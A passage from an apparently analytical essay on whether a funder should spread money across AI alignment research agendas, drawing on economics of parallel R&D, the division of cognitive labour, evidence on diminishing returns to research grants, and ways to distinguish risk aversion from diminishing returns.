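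In Nelson's example, building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one. The second prototype costs $10m, but it saves more than that by raising the chance of at least one good design from 40% to 64%. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1m, building three at once is best. Nelson was minimising expected cost, so the result doesn't depend on risk aversion.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the last row of the table, where the Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first is poor. Compared with that plan, building two at once pays only if a month of delay costs more than about $0.5m. Scherer also objects to a fixed monthly charge for delay. A developer who waits loses the benefit of having the result during that time, so the more valuable the result, the more the developer should spend on parallel work. This second objection strengthens the case for funding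 several alignment agendas at once, if useful results have to arrive before a dangerous system does.

Scherer's own calculations give more support to mixing the two approaches. In one, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success is worth $25,000 a year. If every trial has to run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, with a 66% chance of at least one success. Spreading the trials over two years and stopping early after a success raises the most profitable number to 174 and the chance to 83%. Adding the second year raises profits substantially, but adding a third or fourth hardly raises them at all. In earlier work, he found that the number of trials should also grow after each failed round. To reach a 95% chance of success with trials that each succeed 5% of the time, the cheapest schedule over six periods was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 trials.

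All of this assumes that the funder learns nothing from one trial about the others. Scherer finds a stronger case for working in sequence if completed projects improve later ones. Parallel work has a stronger case if projects can help one another while they are under way. Additional successes may also be useful because the results aren't perfect substitutes, which favours parallel work too.

The atomic bomb programme shows how quickly rankings can change. US authorities began with five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100m, and took four into production. In December 1941 gaseous diffusion and centrifuges had looked best. The authorities withdrew authorisation for the centrifuge plant in November 1942, while diffusion contributed to the material for the Hiroshima bomb. This is one famous success with an enormous budget, so it is weak evidence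 of how often parallel funding works. But a funder who had backed only one of the two favourites of December 1941 could easily have chosen the wrong one.

According to *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, continuing several approaches can give a manager better information, the freedom to choose later and protection against a bad outcome. A risk-neutral funder can value all three, because protection raises the average result when one success is enough. But a firm with a limited budget may do best to shelve the backup once one project is clearly ahead and spend the money on finishing the leader sooner, according to *Dynamic R&D Investment Policies*.

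Learning can even make uncertainty attractive. *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1986) shows that a firm choosing between two projects with the same expected difficulty should always prefer the riskier one, whereas a variance-averse funder would choose the safer one. But a funder can learn from only so many projects, because information is hard to obtain and process, and Chavas and Barham base their conjecture about specialising on this limit. A foundation with two grant officers who can each follow one agenda properly may learn less from ten small pilots than from two.

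### Making the projects different from one another

In Nelson's example, each prototype has an independent chance of being good. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, let a risk-neutral planner choose how similar the projects are. Two teams each pick a project from a range, and projects closer together in the range have more correlated results. Society gets only the value of the better result, because making the same discovery twice adds nothing.

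Economists often expect a risk-neutral planner to choose a corner solution, and here that solution is maximum variety. If moving apart costs nothing and leaves each team's own prospects unchanged, the two teams should go to opposite ends of the range. Dasgupta and Maskin add rising costs for unusual projects so that the planner has to weigh variety against cost. The number of teams is fixed at two, so the model can show which projects to fund but not whether a second team is worth paying for. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that increasing returns to scale could justify having only one.

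The case most like the doubt about alignment agendas appears in a footnote. In basic research there is sometimes only one right way to proceed, and nobody knows which it is, so the results of different projects may be negatively correlated. The same applies to Koopman's target and to the two agendas in the top row of the first table.

Dasgupta and Maskin also conclude that competition makes projects too similar, and they complain that academics choose work that is "far too similar". Suppose one team has a 40% chance of success, and a second team can choose between two projects. One is similar to the first team's project, with a 40% chance of success and a correlation of 0.5 between the two teams' results. The other is independent but has only a 30% chance. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 52% with the similar project and 58% with the independent one, so a funder should want the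 second team to choose the independent project. But if the winner takes a prize and ties share it, the second team expects 26% of the prize from the similar project and 24% from the independent one, so it has a reason to choose the similar project.

Other models don't all agree. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) also studies a winner-takes-all contest, and finds that neither firms nor society have any preference for correlation between projects as such, though the two may disagree about how risky the projects should be. In *The road not taken*, a later model of firms' research portfolios, more intense competition increases the variety of approaches and reduces duplication. Whether alignment researchers will bunch together without a funder's help therefore depends on what they are rewarded for, and these models can't settle the question. The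 value of variety to a funder who needs only one success is much better established than the claim that researchers will supply too little of it.

### Dividing scientists between rival theories

Philosophers of science have asked the same question about dividing researchers rather than money. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses the example of the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a substance. Almost every European chemist accepted it in the 1770s, and by 1804 chemists had abandoned it. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, a forum post critical of Kitcher, quotes his imagined version of the switch. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49. Lavoisier then does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported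 theory, they all switch as soon as they hear the result.

Each chemist acts reasonably, but the community takes a large and unnecessary gamble. Suppose that there are 100 chemists, that exactly one theory is right, and that n chemists working on the right theory will establish it with probability 1 − exp(−0.03n). Koopman's rule assigns 51 chemists to phlogiston before noon and 49 after noon, so only two should move. This division gives a 77.7% chance of establishing the right theory, compared with 48.5% if all 100 work on the favourite.

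Kitcher proposes that less noble motives can produce the division that pure devotion to truth prevents. If scientists want credit, and those who back the winning theory share it, a crowded theory offers each of them less. Suppose the same 100 chemists face evidence that favours one theory by 70% to 30%, and everyone who worked on the right one shares the prize equally. The chemists settle with 87 on the favourite and 13 on its rival, since nobody can then gain by switching. Self-interest therefore gives them a 74.5% chance of success, well above the 66.5% they would have if all of them backed the favourite, but below the 79.6% from the best division, which puts 64 on the favourite and 36 on the rival.

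Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) defends the practice of giving all the credit to the scientist who is first, on the grounds that this reward scheme is especially good at spreading resources efficiently between research programmes. On his page about the *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon found both Kitcher's and Strevens's models fragile, because slightly weakening two key assumptions makes them behave quite differently. The example of the 100 chemists is fragile in the same way. It assumes that everyone knows how many people are working on each theory and how likely each theory is to succeed, and a chemist who was wrong about either could choose a theory that is already crowded.

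Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, separates the question of which division is best from that of how a community can reach it, and argues that institutions inside and outside science help to answer the second. A funder is one such institution, and it can pay for the 64 and the 36 without relying on anyone's vanity. But it has to know what has already been tried, and others may have reasons to hide that. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, point out that firms gain when their competitors work in the wrong direction, so they keep quiet about dead ends and rivals waste money repeating them.

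That silence lowers a funder's chance of success in the earlier example, where agendas A and B each have an independent 50% chance of being viable. Suppose an AI company has already spent $5m on A without success and told nobody. A funder with $10m that believes A is untried will divide its money equally and have a 47.5% chance of success. If the company had published its failure, the funder would have given $2.5m to A and $7.5m to B and had a 50.1% chance.

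## Evidence that returns to research money diminish, and at what scale

The $8m and $2m split came from square-root curves, which make the arithmetic easy but have no evidence behind them. To use the argument, a funder needs to know whether returns to research fall, and how quickly. Suppose, as before, that agenda A produces twice as much as agenda B from the same money, and that each agenda's output is proportional to its funding raised to some power b. The square-root curve has b = 0.5, and b = 1 means constant returns. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of funding adds the same amount of output.

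| Shape of both curves | B's best grant out of $10m |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $3.3m |
| b = 0.4 | $2.4m |
| b = 0.5 | $2.0m |
| b = 0.73 | $0.7m |
| b = 0.84 | $0.1m |
| b = 1 or more | nothing |

The values 0.4, 0.73 and 0.84 all come from one study of Canadian scientists.

### Grants to individual scientists

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology who won grants from Canada's main science funding council in 2002. They compared each researcher's funding over four years with the number of papers published, citations to those papers, citations to the most cited paper and the number of very highly cited papers. They modelled each measure as proportional to funding raised to the power b, so a b below 1 means diminishing returns. For papers, b was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.84 in chemistry and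 0.39 in ecology. For citations, it was 0.76, 1.14 and 0.73. They concluded that returns generally diminish and that councils should prefer many small grants to a few large ones.

Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. None of the three citation figures differs significantly from 1, so constant returns are possible. The ecology estimate of 0.73 has a standard error of 0.18, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.08. B's best grant in the table's example could then range from about $2.5m to nothing. In animal biology, excluding researchers with less than about $25,000 a year raises the figure for papers from 0.40 to 0.98. The strongest evidence for diminishing returns is for very highly cited papers, where b is between 0.22 and 0.43 in all three fields.

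They estimated that the best paper of a researcher with twice the average grant would get 58% more citations than the best paper of a researcher with an average grant, but 14% fewer than the better of the best papers from two researchers with average grants. This has little to do with diminishing returns, because researchers with the same funding differ so much that a second attempt is worth more than doubling the first grant. The two figures imply that the better of two attempts gets about 84% more citations than a single one. Two average grants would therefore win even if doubling a grant raised the citations to a researcher's best paper by 80%, which is close to constant returns. A risk-neutral council that cares only about the best result would fund two researchers.

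Other studies mostly agree that returns level off. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 articles. Nineteen compared grant size with scientific output, and 17 of these found a negative relationship, no relationship, or returns that stagnate or diminish above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants went with more output, but didn't look for a point where returns start to fall. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, a study of 12,720 researchers in Québec, also found diminishing returns, and the most heavily funded researchers did not stand out in output.

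The count of 17 out of 19 gives equal weight to good and bad studies. Of the 24 papers in the review that measured the effect of funding size, ten correlated funding with output without adjusting for other differences between scientists. The thresholds also vary widely. Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health, found that output per laboratory peaked at about $750,000 a year. Another study in the review found that returns to mental-health research began to diminish at about $4.5m per grant. These figures are not directly comparable, because one is an annual total for a laboratory and the other is the total for a whole grant, but neither gives a rule that a funder in another field could apply.

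### The $400,000 peak at NIH

The largest study, *Marginal Returns and Levels of Research Grant Support among Scientists* (Lauer, Roychowdhury and colleagues, 2017), came from inside NIH and analysed more than 71,000 scientists whom the agency funded between 1996 and 2014. According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* (Wahls, 2018), it found that the marginal return, in citations adjusted for field and year, is highest at about $400,000 a year per scientist. At $200,000 and at $800,000, the next dollar brings only about 25% to 40% as much. Wahls, a biochemist, wants NIH to give each scientist it funds between $200,000 and $800,000 a year. He calculates that this would free $4.2bn, enough to fund about 10,500 more scientists at $400,000 each.

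A funder should increase a laboratory's grant past the point where the next dollar does the most good, because the laboratory has to get through its less productive early dollars before it reaches the productive ones. The funder should stop when the next dollar does no better than the average dollar so far. Suppose the marginal return rises steadily from zero to a peak at $400,000 and then falls steadily to zero at $1.2m. A funder with many identical laboratories to choose from should give each of them about $690,000, which yields 27% more from the same budget than grants of $400,000.

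Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, found two other problems in NIH's analysis and described them on Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data. One concerned the graphs that NIH published in 2017 to support a limit on grants. Both axes were logarithmic, and a curve that flattens on such a graph can still be getting steeper on an ordinary one. The data fell below a straight dashed line that NIH had drawn for comparison, but that line had a slope of about 4.5, so the graph showed only that output grew more slowly than funding raised to the power 4.5.

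His more serious objection, in Calling Bullshit's *The Rule of 21, Part 2*, is that NIH compared different people. He imagines three scientists who each have constant returns. The best produces four times as much per dollar as the worst and over 60% more than the middle one. If reviewers do their job, the best scientist gets the most money. A smooth curve through the three points then flattens at the top, which suggests that the next dollar would achieve 2.4 times as much with the middle scientist as with the best one. But moving money from the best scientist to the middle one would reduce output.

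The same comparison can also hide diminishing returns. In the running example, A gets $8m and produces 5.66 units of progress, and B gets $2m and produces 1.41, so both produce 0.71 units per $1m. Each agenda's returns diminish quickly, but a plot of output against funding across the two agendas would show constant returns, because the funder has given more money to the more productive one.

How much this matters depends on how well reviewers predict which projects will be productive. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008. Among funded projects, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, after controlling for the scientist's record and institution. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed these data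 for the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% and found that scores predicted productivity poorly. So reviewers do select better scientists, but probably not precisely enough for selection to explain the whole curve.

### Papers that would have appeared anyway

Because scientists also publish without grants, counting all their papers can make returns appear to diminish when they are constant. Suppose a professor on a university salary would write 10 papers in five years with no grant, and every $100,000 in grants adds one more. The professor would publish 11 papers with a $100,000 grant and 14 with a $400,000 grant. The smaller grant would appear to produce three times as many papers per dollar, and a power curve through the two points would have b = 0.17. Fortin and Currie counted all of a researcher's papers, regardless of who funded them, so some of the curvature they found could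 come from this effect. Wahls reports that a scientist's first standard NIH grant yields about five publications and a third grant adds about one. If some of the first five would have appeared without the grant, the comparison exaggerates the fall in returns.

Economists have measured how much NIH grants add to what applicants would publish anyway. An application's chance of funding changes sharply around a cutoff score, which let them separate the effect of the money from the applicant's ability. Unsuccessful applicants published about 14 papers over five years. A grant, worth $1.7m on average, added only about 1.2 papers over that period and roughly twice that over ten years. Some unsuccessful applicants may have found money elsewhere, which could partly explain the small difference. This method gives better evidence of cause than comparing rich and poor laboratories, but it covers only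 applicants close to the cutoff. Their low return is consistent with diminishing returns, but also with a return that is low and constant at every level of funding.

To address this problem, Fortin and Currie also followed the same researchers over time. Those whose grants increased in 2006–2009 did not, on average, publish more than before. But the council didn't raise grants at random, and a few years may be too short for extra money to lead to more publications.

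All of these studies also have to treat papers or citations as what funders want. In *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) find that NIH's grants to universities are more cost-effective at producing papers and citations, while research by NIH's own staff leads more effectively to clinical use. A funder could therefore rank the two differently depending on which outcome it counts.

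In May 2017 NIH announced that it would limit each scientist to the equivalent of three standard grants, but it dropped the plan about a month later after an outcry. NIH had argued that productivity falls as a laboratory's funding rises. It had also argued that discovery is unpredictable, so funding more people to work on a wider range of problems might produce more important results. In 2026 it proposed a cap again, this time of two, three or four grants. According to R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others*, 10.7% of NIH's lead investigators held three or more research project grants in 2025, and a three-grant cap would pay for 3,020 more investigators. NIH published its response to the public comments in August 2026, as *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*.

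Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* supports the aims of such a limit but objects that the studies behind it are correlational and use the wrong measures. It suggests an experiment in which NIH would randomly assign applications to two tracks, one of which would favour new investigators and those with a single grant. NIH makes enough grants to learn something from this, but an alignment funder that makes thirty a year probably doesn't.

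### From one laboratory to a whole agenda

Even if we knew exactly how returns diminish within a laboratory, we would not know how they diminish across an agenda. A funder who has given one laboratory enough can move on to the next one in the same agenda, as with the ten interpretability projects in the earlier example. If an agenda has 20 equally good laboratories that do best with $690,000 each, its returns are constant until all 20 have that amount, which takes about $14m. Diminishing returns therefore give a funder with $10m no reason to support a second agenda.

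An agenda as a whole can have sharply diminishing returns even when each laboratory uses extra money as well as it used its first dollar, if the laboratories are all doing the same experiments.

Aagaard and colleagues covered only individuals and groups, deliberately leaving out studies of institutions and disciplines. Wahls (2018), in *High cost of bias*, argues that returns also diminish for institutions. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018), he studied institutions that received between $3m and $440m a year and found that those with more money were less productive in papers and citations. But a university contains many research areas, and the objections about ability and unfunded papers apply to it as well. For research groups, *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* describes a general finding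 that a group needs about five to eight members to be effective, and that there is no conclusive evidence that growing further helps.

An agenda's funder needs to know how much worse the next laboratory is than the last one. Li and Agha probably come closest to measuring this. A funder who moves one standard deviation down NIH's ranking loses about 15% of the citations per grant. On a square-root curve, by contrast, quadrupling the budget halves the marginal return. Fang and colleagues' result implies an even flatter curve near the top, since a funder who can't tell the best applications from the very good ones should expect about the same return from either.

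NIH, however, has unusually many strong applicants. Wahls notes that about three quarters of its applicants get no funding each year and that many of them have worthwhile projects. An alignment agenda might have ten capable groups in the world, and the eleventh might consist of people who are still learning the subject. The slow decline at NIH suggests that a large, established field can absorb a lot of money, but it is weak evidence of how a young field would respond to a sudden increase.

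### Whole fields and logarithmic returns

Economists have also studied returns at the much larger scale of an industry or a technology. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) start from the accounting identity that a technology's growth rate equals the number of researchers times the productivity of each. If growth is steady while the number of researchers rises exponentially, productivity per researcher must be falling. Bloom and colleagues report this pattern in computer chips, agriculture and medicine, and say they find it everywhere they look.

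Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that research has become less productive depends on measuring progress as a percentage. An essay published by the OECD illustrates this with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to about 150. Annual growth therefore slowed from 1.5% to 1%, which counts as a fall in research productivity on Bloom and colleagues' measure. Measured in bushels, productivity did not fall, because roughly the same effort added about the same amount of corn per acre each year.

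Choosing units is harder for alignment, which has no standard measure like the bushel. A funder can stretch or compress parts of any scale of "progress", and this can change whether returns appear to diminish. The scale is arbitrary unless the funder specifies what the progress is for. If only avoiding catastrophe matters, the right unit is a percentage point of the probability of avoiding it, and a study that counted alignment papers would have to show how papers affect that probability.

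Spending more over time also differs from spending more at once. Falling productivity over fifty years suggests that a field uses up its easier ideas, but it doesn't show whether $20m this year would achieve twice as much as $10m. The record of drug research is similarly hard to interpret. The number of drugs that US regulators approve per billion dollars of research has fallen dramatically since 1950, according to a chart in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, but the regulators' standards, the diseases targeted and the competing treatments also changed over that period.

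A common assumption is that returns to a whole field are logarithmic. This follows if a problem's cost is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, as in the earlier example of projects that might cost anything from $100,000 to $100m. The marginal return is then inversely proportional to the money already spent. If two equally promising agendas have received $50m and $5m, the next dollar does ten times as much in the one that has received $5m.

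Logarithmic returns are a strong assumption. They imply that a dollar added after the first $1bn achieves a thousandth as much as a dollar added after the first $1m. On a smooth power curve that matches Tomasik's guess about his own giving, it still achieves 30% to 50% as much. Logarithmic returns also fit only problems whose difficulty is unknown across many orders of magnitude, not those with a known threshold.

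### Judgments about alignment agendas

The studies above measure papers and citations per dollar, mostly for individual scientists, mostly in medicine and mostly in North America, and none covers an alignment agenda. The claim that returns to an alignment agenda diminish is therefore a judgment, as is any figure for where this begins. The claim may well be right, since a small field that kept receiving more money would probably end up hiring weaker people or funding weaker projects.

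In *How much Diversity of AGI-Risk Organizations is Optimal?* (2015), Peter McCluskey, an investor and donor, accepts that giving to a single charity is a good starting rule, but says that diminishing returns are the main way to reconcile giving to several charities with pure altruism. He is replying to an 80,000 Hours article that argued against diminishing returns. He judges that its examples are mostly charities that promote causes to a wide public, for which a well-known name makes further growth easier, and that research organisations gain much less from size.

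He expects returns to fall once an organisation grows beyond two or three people. Founders usually influence important decisions more than later employees do, and some research needs exceptionally able people, who are rare, so only small organisations can consist mostly of them. He also thinks donors underfund new organisations because they wait for a record of success, and a new charity is often bad at raising money and may wait months for a large grant. The period when donations help most may be short. He had given moderate sums to two new organisations before they received large grants, and suspected he had come close to filling their funding gaps himself.

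McCluskey offers reasons and personal experience but no data, and he wrote when the field was much smaller. His claim is also about organisations, so, like the laboratory studies, it would justify starting a fifth small group on the same agenda as readily as starting a second agenda. He argues for more agendas because of a different worry, that everyone in the field may share a false assumption that no prominent person has questioned. That is a version of the doubt about whether an agenda can work at all, and it would favour a variety of agendas even if every organisation had constant returns.

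In a model that applies directly to agendas, one writer on altruistic investing compares alignment research to drawing ideas from an urn, where any idea might be the one needed. Researchers draw the most promising ideas first, so each further draw is worth less. He also considers a model in which alignment needs a fixed amount of research, and money matters only if the total would otherwise fall just short. He rejects this second model because people tend to think extra research is worth more when there is less of it, but he admits he had no strong justification for the formulas he chose.

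In the urn model, how fast returns diminish depends on how well researchers can tell which ideas are promising. Suppose exactly one idea is right. If the top-ranked idea has a 20% chance of being it and each later one has 80% of the chance of the one before, the first five ideas have a 67% chance of including the right one, and the next five add only 22 points. But if there are 20 ideas and researchers can't rank them at all, each group of five adds 25 points, and returns stay constant until all 20 have been tried. Fang and colleagues' finding about review scores suggests that experts may be poor at this ranking even in established fields. In alignment, where researchers disagree about which agendas make sense, the ranking could easily be worse, which would weaken the model's support for diminishing returns.

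AI systems that can do research would affect the two arguments differently. McCluskey's argument depends on a shortage of exceptional people, which would matter less if a funder could get good research by paying for computing time. An agenda would then behave more like agenda C in the earlier example, although the people able to check the results might become the new limit. Faster research would use up an agenda's best ideas sooner without adding any to the urn, so a funder who splits its budget because each agenda has few good ideas would still have a reason to do so.

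## How to tell which reason an allocation rests on

An outsider who sees grants of $8m to agenda A and $2m to agenda B can't tell the reason from the amounts, since both versions of the running example lead to that split. A longer record of the same funder's grants may not settle the question either. The risk-averse funder chooses the split with the highest value of

1.3x + y − 0.025(x² + y²),

in which the last term is a charge for risk. Now suppose that a risk-neutral funder is certain about results, and that its returns diminish along a different curve from the square root. In A, $x million produces 1.3x − 0.025x² units of progress, and in B, $y million produces y − 0.025y². Added together, these give the same expression. The two funders will make the same grants at every budget, and fifty years of their accounts would not show which of them dislikes risk.

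Just and Just (2011), in *Global identification of risk preferences with revealed preference data*, show that this problem is general. Economists often infer how risk averse producers are from what they produce, by assuming a form for the risk attitude and a form for the technology and then estimating the parameters of each. Just and Just find that many pairs of forms satisfy the same conditions for a best choice. The form an economist assumes for the technology, or for the risks the producer perceives, therefore determines which risk attitude will fit. The estimates can still look sound by the usual statistics, and more observations don't help.

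Beliefs about risk cause the same problem as technology. A funder with risk aversion γ = 0.05 who thinks each agenda has a standard deviation of 1 unit per $1m has the same risk charge as a funder with γ = 0.0125 who thinks the standard deviation is 2 units. An outsider might learn the size of the charge, but not how much of it comes from the funder's risk aversion and how much from the funder's belief about how risky the research is.

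An outside estimate of the returns would help only if it were accurate. With linear returns, independent agendas and standard deviations of 1, the $8m/$2m split implies that γ equals the gap between the two average returns divided by 6. A gap of 0.3 gives a γ of 0.05. If the funder thought the gap was 0.1, its γ would be 0.017, and an outsider who assumed 0.3 would judge it three times as risk-averse as it is.

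### Recovering attitudes to risk from production records

An economist who knows the right functional forms may still have trouble estimating their parameters. Lence (2009), in *Joint Estimation of Risk Preferences and Technology*, tested this by simulating farmers whose attitudes to risk he already knew. The farmers chose two inputs to maximise their expected utility, facing risks matched to historical farm data. Lence then tried to recover their attitudes to risk from their choices, using a utility function that let risk aversion rise or fall with wealth.

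He concluded that typical production data are unlikely to show how risk aversion changes with wealth. Even with a simpler curve, his estimates of risk aversion were biased, and they got much worse when the samples or the shocks to farm income were small. Risk aversion would be harder to estimate for alignment funders than for his farmers, because there are few funders and their results have no market price.

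Wu and Guan (2012), in *Joint Estimation of Risk Preferences and Technology*, a conference paper with the same main title as Lence's, blame his estimation method. The method searches for the values that bring certain averages in the data closest to zero. Wu and Guan argue that very different values brought those averages almost equally close, so the method gave little basis for choosing between them. They repeated one of his simulations, which used one number for the strength of the farmers' risk aversion (true value 3) and another for how that strength changed with wealth (true value 0).

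When Wu and Guan fixed the wealth number at 0, their estimates of the strength approached 3 as the samples grew. When they fixed it at −12, the estimates were too low. The wealth number was hard to estimate even when they supplied the right strength and 10,000 observations. They recommend methods that report every value consistent with the data rather than a single best estimate.

Wu and Guan's reply makes Lence's conclusion less bleak, but it doesn't answer Just and Just. They generated their data from the same model they then estimated, so the model was guaranteed to have the right form. Even then, they estimated the strength of risk aversion well only when they already knew the other parameter. With a research funder, this would be like an outsider already knowing the returns curve and needing to find only γ.

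It is much easier to tell which reason an allocation rests on when an experimenter sets the results. *Bounding risk aversion* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2026) studies choices between claims that each pay out in one specified state of the world. Its method finds upper and lower limits on a person's risk aversion, assuming that the person maximises expected satisfaction but not assuming any particular satisfaction curve. Nobody can write an alignment grant as a claim of this kind, because funders disagree about what it would achieve in each state.

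### Changing one fact at a time

A funder's response to a change in circumstances is better evidence of why it spreads its funding than the original split is. Each row of the table changes one fact in the running example. The table distinguishes two kinds of risk-averse funder, because such a funder may care about the progress of the whole field or only about the progress from its own grants.

| Change | Diminishing returns | Risk aversion about the field's total | Risk aversion about the funder's own effect |
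|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 |
| Budget falls to $5m | 4 / 1 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Budget rises to $20m | 16 / 4 | 13 / 7 | 13 / 7 |
| Variance of A's results doubles | 8 / 2 | 5.3 / 4.7 | 5.3 / 4.7 |
| A and B become perfectly correlated | 8 / 2 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Other funders give B $4m | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 8 / 2 |
| Other funders give A $4m | 7.2 / 2.8 | 6 / 4 | 8 / 2 |

All entries are the funder's own grants to A and B in $m.

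With square-root curves, the best division is four to one at any budget. A risk-averse funder instead wants A to have $6m more than B, because beyond that gap the added risk of giving A more outweighs its higher average return. The first $6m therefore goes to A, and A and B share every later dollar equally.

In the variance row, the funder learns that A's results are more uncertain than it thought, although their average is the same. A risk-neutral funder would not change its allocation, but a risk-averse funder would move $2.7m from A to B. In the next row, the funder learns that A and B will succeed or fail together, so the variance of the total is 100 however the $10m is divided. Funding B then doesn't reduce risk, so a risk-averse funder has no reason to accept B's lower average return.

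A funder's response to other funders' gifts can show whether it cares about the field or its own record. If others give B $4m, B already has more than a funder with diminishing returns would want it to have, and others have already provided the hedge that a funder averse to risk about the whole field would want. Both put everything into A. A funder averse to risk about its own effect keeps its $2m in B, because other funders' grants don't protect its own results. If others give A $4m instead, all three funders choose differently from one another, but the differences are small enough for ordinary noise in grantmaking to hide them.

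Some news doesn't help an outsider tell the two reasons apart. If A's average returns rise by 10% and nothing else changes, the funder with diminishing returns moves to $8.3m and $1.7m, and the risk-averse funder moves to $9.3m and $0.7m. An outsider who saw either change would learn only that the funder responds to returns.

One test, which needs no change in circumstances, is to compare what the funder expects the last dollar in each agenda to achieve. At the $8m/$2m split, a funder who splits the money because of diminishing returns expects 0.35 units per $1m from each agenda. A risk-averse funder expects 1.3 units per $1m from A and 1.0 from B, but still funds B.

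This test can also detect a mixture of motives. If returns diminish half as quickly as on the curve 1.3x − 0.025x², and γ is 0.025 instead of 0.05, the best split is still $8m and $2m, but the last dollars now yield 1.1 units per $1m in A and 0.95 in B. The gap of 0.15 is half what it was when risk aversion was the only reason. Doubling the variance of A's results moves this funder to $6.4m and $3.6m, about halfway between the two pure cases. Perfect correlation moves it to $10m and nothing, as it would a funder with no diminishing returns, so the correlation test would not detect the diminishing returns that are half of its reason for splitting.

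The weakness of the last-dollar test is that it relies on estimated returns. A difference between 1.3 and 1.0 is small compared with the usual uncertainty about what a research grant will achieve. Staff who already know the planned split may also adjust their estimates to justify it, perhaps without noticing. To reduce this bias, a foundation should collect the estimates before anyone proposes the amounts.

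### Where the tests mislead

The budget test depends on how the funder's caution changes with its budget. The table assumes that γ stays at 0.05. If γ instead halves whenever the budget doubles, the funder has a version of *constant relative risk aversion*, under which a person puts the same share of their wealth into a given gamble however rich they are. With $20m, the funder's γ is 0.025, so it wants A to have $12m more than B and gives A $16m and B $4m. With $5m, it gives A $4m and B $1m. Diminishing returns produced the same grants at both budgets.

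The test can also fail in the opposite direction. The risk-neutral funder from the beginning of this section, whose returns follow 1.3x − 0.025x² and y − 0.025y², would divide $20m into $13m and $7m. An observer who expected diminishing returns to produce constant shares would wrongly conclude that this funder was risk averse. So the budget test is useful only to someone who already knows the shape of one of the curves, which is the obstacle that Just and Just describe.

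A funder's response to variance is a better test, but the direction of the response matters. Like Grossman and Shapiro's firm, a risk-neutral funder that can learn as it goes may prefer riskier projects, so it might give A more after learning that A is riskier. Only a move away from A suggests risk aversion.

Correlation also matters to a risk-neutral funder if the agendas are substitutes, because a second agenda adds little if it is likely to fail whenever the first does. A funder who stops splitting money between two agendas after learning that they share an assumption may therefore be maximising the chance that at least one succeeds. The correlation test works only when the total value is the sum of the values of the individual successes.

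The last-dollar test can also mislead when agendas are substitutes, so an outsider has to apply it to the funder's actual goal, not to each agenda separately. Take the funder who was 50% confident that A was viable and 20% confident about B, and who divided $10m into $7.3m and $2.7m. At the rate of the last dollar, another $1m in either agenda would raise the chance that at least one succeeds by 1.5 percentage points. The same $1m would raise A's own chance of success by 1.7 points or B's by 2.7, so an outsider who compared only these figures might think the funder was giving too much to A for some reason other than results. B's larger gain is discounted more because A is fairly likely to succeed anyway, and if it does, B's success adds nothing to the chance that at least one succeeds.

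A funder may also split money for the satisfaction of giving to both agendas, which economists call *warm glow*. This motive can be mistaken for either diminishing returns or risk aversion. A funder who simply likes having an $8m programme in A and a $2m programme in B would keep that split if A became riskier, if the agendas became correlated or if others gave B $4m. Testing only the funder's response to risk would suggest risk neutrality and diminishing returns, while testing only the response to other people's gifts would suggest aversion to risk about the funder's own effect. Using both tests rules out both explanations. They are also ruled out if the funder doesn't respond to risk and the last dollar is expected to achieve more in A than in B.

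### An experiment with donors

In *Warm glow, information, and inefficient charitable giving* (2011), Null tried to separate warm glow from risk aversion by changing the facts real donors faced. Participants gave at most $100 each to large aid charities, and an earlier version of the paper treats returns as constant over such small gifts. On that assumption, diminishing returns can't explain why donors split their gifts, which leaves warm glow and risk aversion as possible explanations.

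The 205 participants belonged to Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California's East Bay. These clubs raise money for good causes. Each participant first divided $100 of research money between their own club and three charities that fight poverty abroad: CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America. They then decided how to share the charities' part among the three under different matching rates. At a rate of 50¢, for example, the experimenter adds 50¢ to every dollar. To make the choices matter, Null picked one decision by one participant at random and paid it out.

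In the first decision, all three charities had a matching rate of $1. About 70% of the participants gave to more than one charity, and most of these divided their gift equally. In the second decision the rates were 50¢, $1 and $1.50, assigned to the charities at random, and in the third they were 50¢, $1.25 and $1. At the second decision's rates, splitting $90 equally attracts $90 in matching funds, while giving it all to the charity with the highest rate attracts $135. A donor who had been happy to divide money equally at equal rates, and who cared only about what the money achieved, should have given it all to that charity.

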